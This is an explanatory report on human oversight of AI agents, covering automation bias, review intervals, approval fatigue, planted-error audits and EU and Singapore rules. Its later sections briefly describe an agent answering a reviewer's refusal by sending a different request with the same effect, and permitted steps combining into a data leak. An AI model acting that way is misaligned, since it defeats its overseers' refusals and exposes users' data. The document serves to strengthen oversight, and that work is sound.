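The clearest figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

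| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings, good suggestion | Correct ratings, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The order of the cases matters for feedback loops because, if an agent drifts slowly, its reviewer sees good work first and may have learned to trust the agent by the time the work gets worse. Expertise helped, but even the most experienced readers got more than half of the misleading cases wrong.

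Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. NEJM Clinician reports a randomised trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI course diagnosed six fictitious patients. They could consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did. Those whose version contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, stresses that consulting the model was voluntary, so the physicians could have avoided the errors by working alone.

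People supervise an agent differently as they gain experience with it. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with roughly 750 sessions do so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupt more often, in about 9% of the agent's stretches of work compared with about 5% for new users. Users thus seem to move from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in. This may use their attention better when the work can be undone, but stepping in is too late once a command has deleted data. However, the people who reach 750 sessions may have been more confident from the start.

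### How much a review interval can achieve

Checkpoints can fail because they are too rare or because reviewers miss too much. In a simple model of a loop that drifts, the harm in each round equals the number of rounds since a review last found the drift and reset the loop. Over twelve rounds without review, the total harm is 1 + 2 + … + 12 = 78.

If a person reviews the work after every third round and always catches the drift, each group of three rounds causes 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 units of harm, and the total is 24. If each review catches the drift only half the time, some groups start from a higher level. Each consecutive miss adds 3 to every round in the next group, or 9 in all. The average numbers of consecutive misses before the second, third and fourth groups are 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so the expected total is

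24 + 9 × (0.5 + 0.75 + 0.875) ≈ 43

The same method gives totals for other schedules.

| Review schedule | Chance of catching the drift | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 78 |
| After every third round | 100% | 24 |
| After every third round | 50% | 43 |
| After round 6 only | 80% | 49 |
| After every round | 20% | 41 |
| After every round | 5% | 65 |

Three reviews with a 50% catch rate prevent about as much harm as 11 reviews with a 20% catch rate, but each of the three prevents about 12 units of harm, compared with about 3 for each of the 11. A review after the last round comes too late to affect the total. If the 11 reviews were as poor as those of Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts, they would prevent much less harm than the three.

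In the model, a reviewer's misses are independent, but automation bias suggests that someone who misses the drift once is more likely to miss it again. If half of all reviewers always catch the drift and the other half never do, the average result of reviewing every third round is 51, midway between 24 and 78. A second reviewer would then help more than another review by the same person.

Whether harm grows from round to round matters even more. If each round did the same amount of harm whatever came before, resetting the loop would prevent none of it, and a reviewer could help only by stopping the run or blocking an action. A reset requires clean files and usually a new conversation, as well as a rejection. No particular interval between reviews follows from the model. Shukla and colleagues advise reviewing code after three rounds, but nobody has tested that advice against an alternative.

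### Fewer and better-prepared reviews

If frequent prompts train people to approve, adding checkpoints can make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument by modelling a reviewer whose attention falls with each request. In the model, the agent is safest when it requests review of only some of its actions. The result comes from a model applied to scored agent actions, not from an experiment with people, and it depends on how fast attention falls.

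The share of harmful actions a reviewer catches can depend on how many actions they have to review. Suppose an agent takes 500 actions a day, five of them harmful. A reviewer who sees all 500 catches 10% of the harmful ones, and a reviewer who sees only 50 catches 60%.

harm caught = harmful actions × share shown to the reviewer × share the reviewer catches

A reviewer who sees every action catches 0.5 harmful ones a day. If a filter selects 50 actions that include four of the five harmful ones, the reviewer catches 2.4. But if the filter is no better than random, the 50 actions include only 0.5 harmful ones on average, and the reviewer catches 0.3. In this example, showing the reviewer fewer actions is safer only if the filter selects more than a sixth of the harmful ones.

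Industry is moving toward selective human review. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft has argued that agents should refer only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, and Anthropic and Perplexity have named approval fatigue as a central weakness.

Yan's results give reason not to expect too much from filtering. The filtering model forwarded all seven unrequested actions and only three necessary ones, so participants should have refused most of the prompts they saw. They still approved 46% of the unrequested actions, slightly more than the group that saw everything. Reviewers who trust a filter can mistake its prompts for a formality. The study was too short to test what happens after hundreds of prompts, when reducing their number should help most.

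Writing clear approval requests may therefore matter as much as sending fewer of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that prompts should show whether the user could undo the action. According to a case study in IMDA's framework, Tencent's coding agent explains complex commands and their side effects in plain language. For a database backup, it tells the user that the command will compress a copy and leave the original unchanged. These explanations can help only if they are accurate, and an agent that writes its own may pass its mistakes on to the reviewer.

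A company also needs to know whether its reviewers are still paying attention. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) proposes planting known errors in the agent's output and counting how many the reviewer misses. Companies could also rotate reviewers between tasks, choose reviewers with the right expertise, and exclude anyone who benefits when the work is approved. For example, an employee whose bonus depends on engagement is a poor choice to approve the company's posts.

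Planting errors would give a rough estimate of the catch rate used in the interval model. A reviewer who catches 10 out of 20 planted errors could have a true rate from about 27% to 73%. The planted errors also have to resemble real ones, and each adds to the reviewer's workload.

### When to ask

Review at fixed intervals needs no measure of harm and no guess about which actions are dangerous. It also shows the reviewer the combined effect of several rounds, which matters because permitted steps can add up to something nobody would have approved. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) addresses this problem. Reading a customer list, saving a file and uploading it to a shared folder might each be permitted, although together they leak the list. But with fixed intervals, most reviews are of healthy runs, and any irreversible action between two checkpoints goes ahead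 without review.

Human review before irreversible actions prevents the damage they would cause and requires few review requests, if the scaffold recognises them. It does little to stop slow drift in reversible work. A reviewer who sees one payment at a time may also fail to notice that the agent has begun making too many.

A trigger brings in a person only when something looks wrong. Claude Code's automatic mode already works this way. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the agent returns to asking the user. To catch drifting harm, the scaffold could request a review after any round in which the harm score reaches 4, and repeat the request after each later round until someone resets the loop.

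| Twelve rounds of drift | Reviews always catch it | Reviews catch it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| After every third round | 24 | 43 |
| When harm in a round reaches 4 | 30 | 35 |

The trigger reacts a little later than the fixed schedule, but a missed review does less harm because the next request comes after one round instead of three. The larger difference is in the number of reviews. If one run in ten drifts, reviewing every third round takes 30 reviews over the ten runs. A trigger that also stops about one in nine healthy runs, like the cumulative sum with h = 2, would take three to five. This advantage disappears if the measure doesn't detect the harm, and asking the same person again may produce the same answer.

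Given the work each kind of checkpoint requires, it seems best for the company to use all three for different purposes: approval before publishing any claim about a competitor, review triggered by the count of false claims, and an occasional review of a whole week's posts for problems the checker doesn't count. This last review could be rare and thorough because it would not have to catch every bad post before publication.

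Under any of these schedules, an agent may respond to a refusal by trying another route. For example, a reviewer who rejects an upload may get a different request with the same effect a few turns later. The scaffold can reduce this problem by showing the reviewer earlier refusals alongside the new request.

### What the rules require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that they can be "effectively overseen by natural persons during the period in which they are in use". High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and some safety-critical products, so the duty would cover an agent that ranks job applicants but usually not one that writes social media posts.

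The duty is not yet in force. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Article 14 requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it sets no review interval or autonomy level. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice problems, disregard its output and stop it safely. Several of the autonomy levels described by Feng and colleagues could meet these requirements, although an observer with only an off switch might struggle to disregard individual outputs before they take effect. The closest requirement to a fixed checkpoint applies to remote biometric identification,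 where, with some exceptions, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

The article also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias. The trial of AI-trained physicians suggests that awareness alone won't be enough. Tests with planted errors would be a better way to judge whether oversight is effective than a training certificate.

IMDA's framework is voluntary guidance written for agents. It advises organisations to "define significant checkpoints or action boundaries that require human approval". It recommends approval for high-stakes and irreversible actions, such as payments and permanent deletion, and for unusual behaviour, such as entering a system outside the agent's task. Users may add their own limits. The framework describes four degrees of human involvement, based on the levels of Feng and colleagues, but doesn't prescribe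 one. Its advice on oversight ties checkpoints to kinds of action instead of a number of rounds.

The guidance advises organisations to check their reviewers by tracking how often they reject or change the agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A low rejection rate or very fast answers can indicate rubber-stamping. Both figures are easy to collect but ambiguous, because a good agent also produces few rejections. A company whose reviewers approve 97% of requests would need to plant errors to find out whether the agent is good or the reviewers are rubber-stamping.
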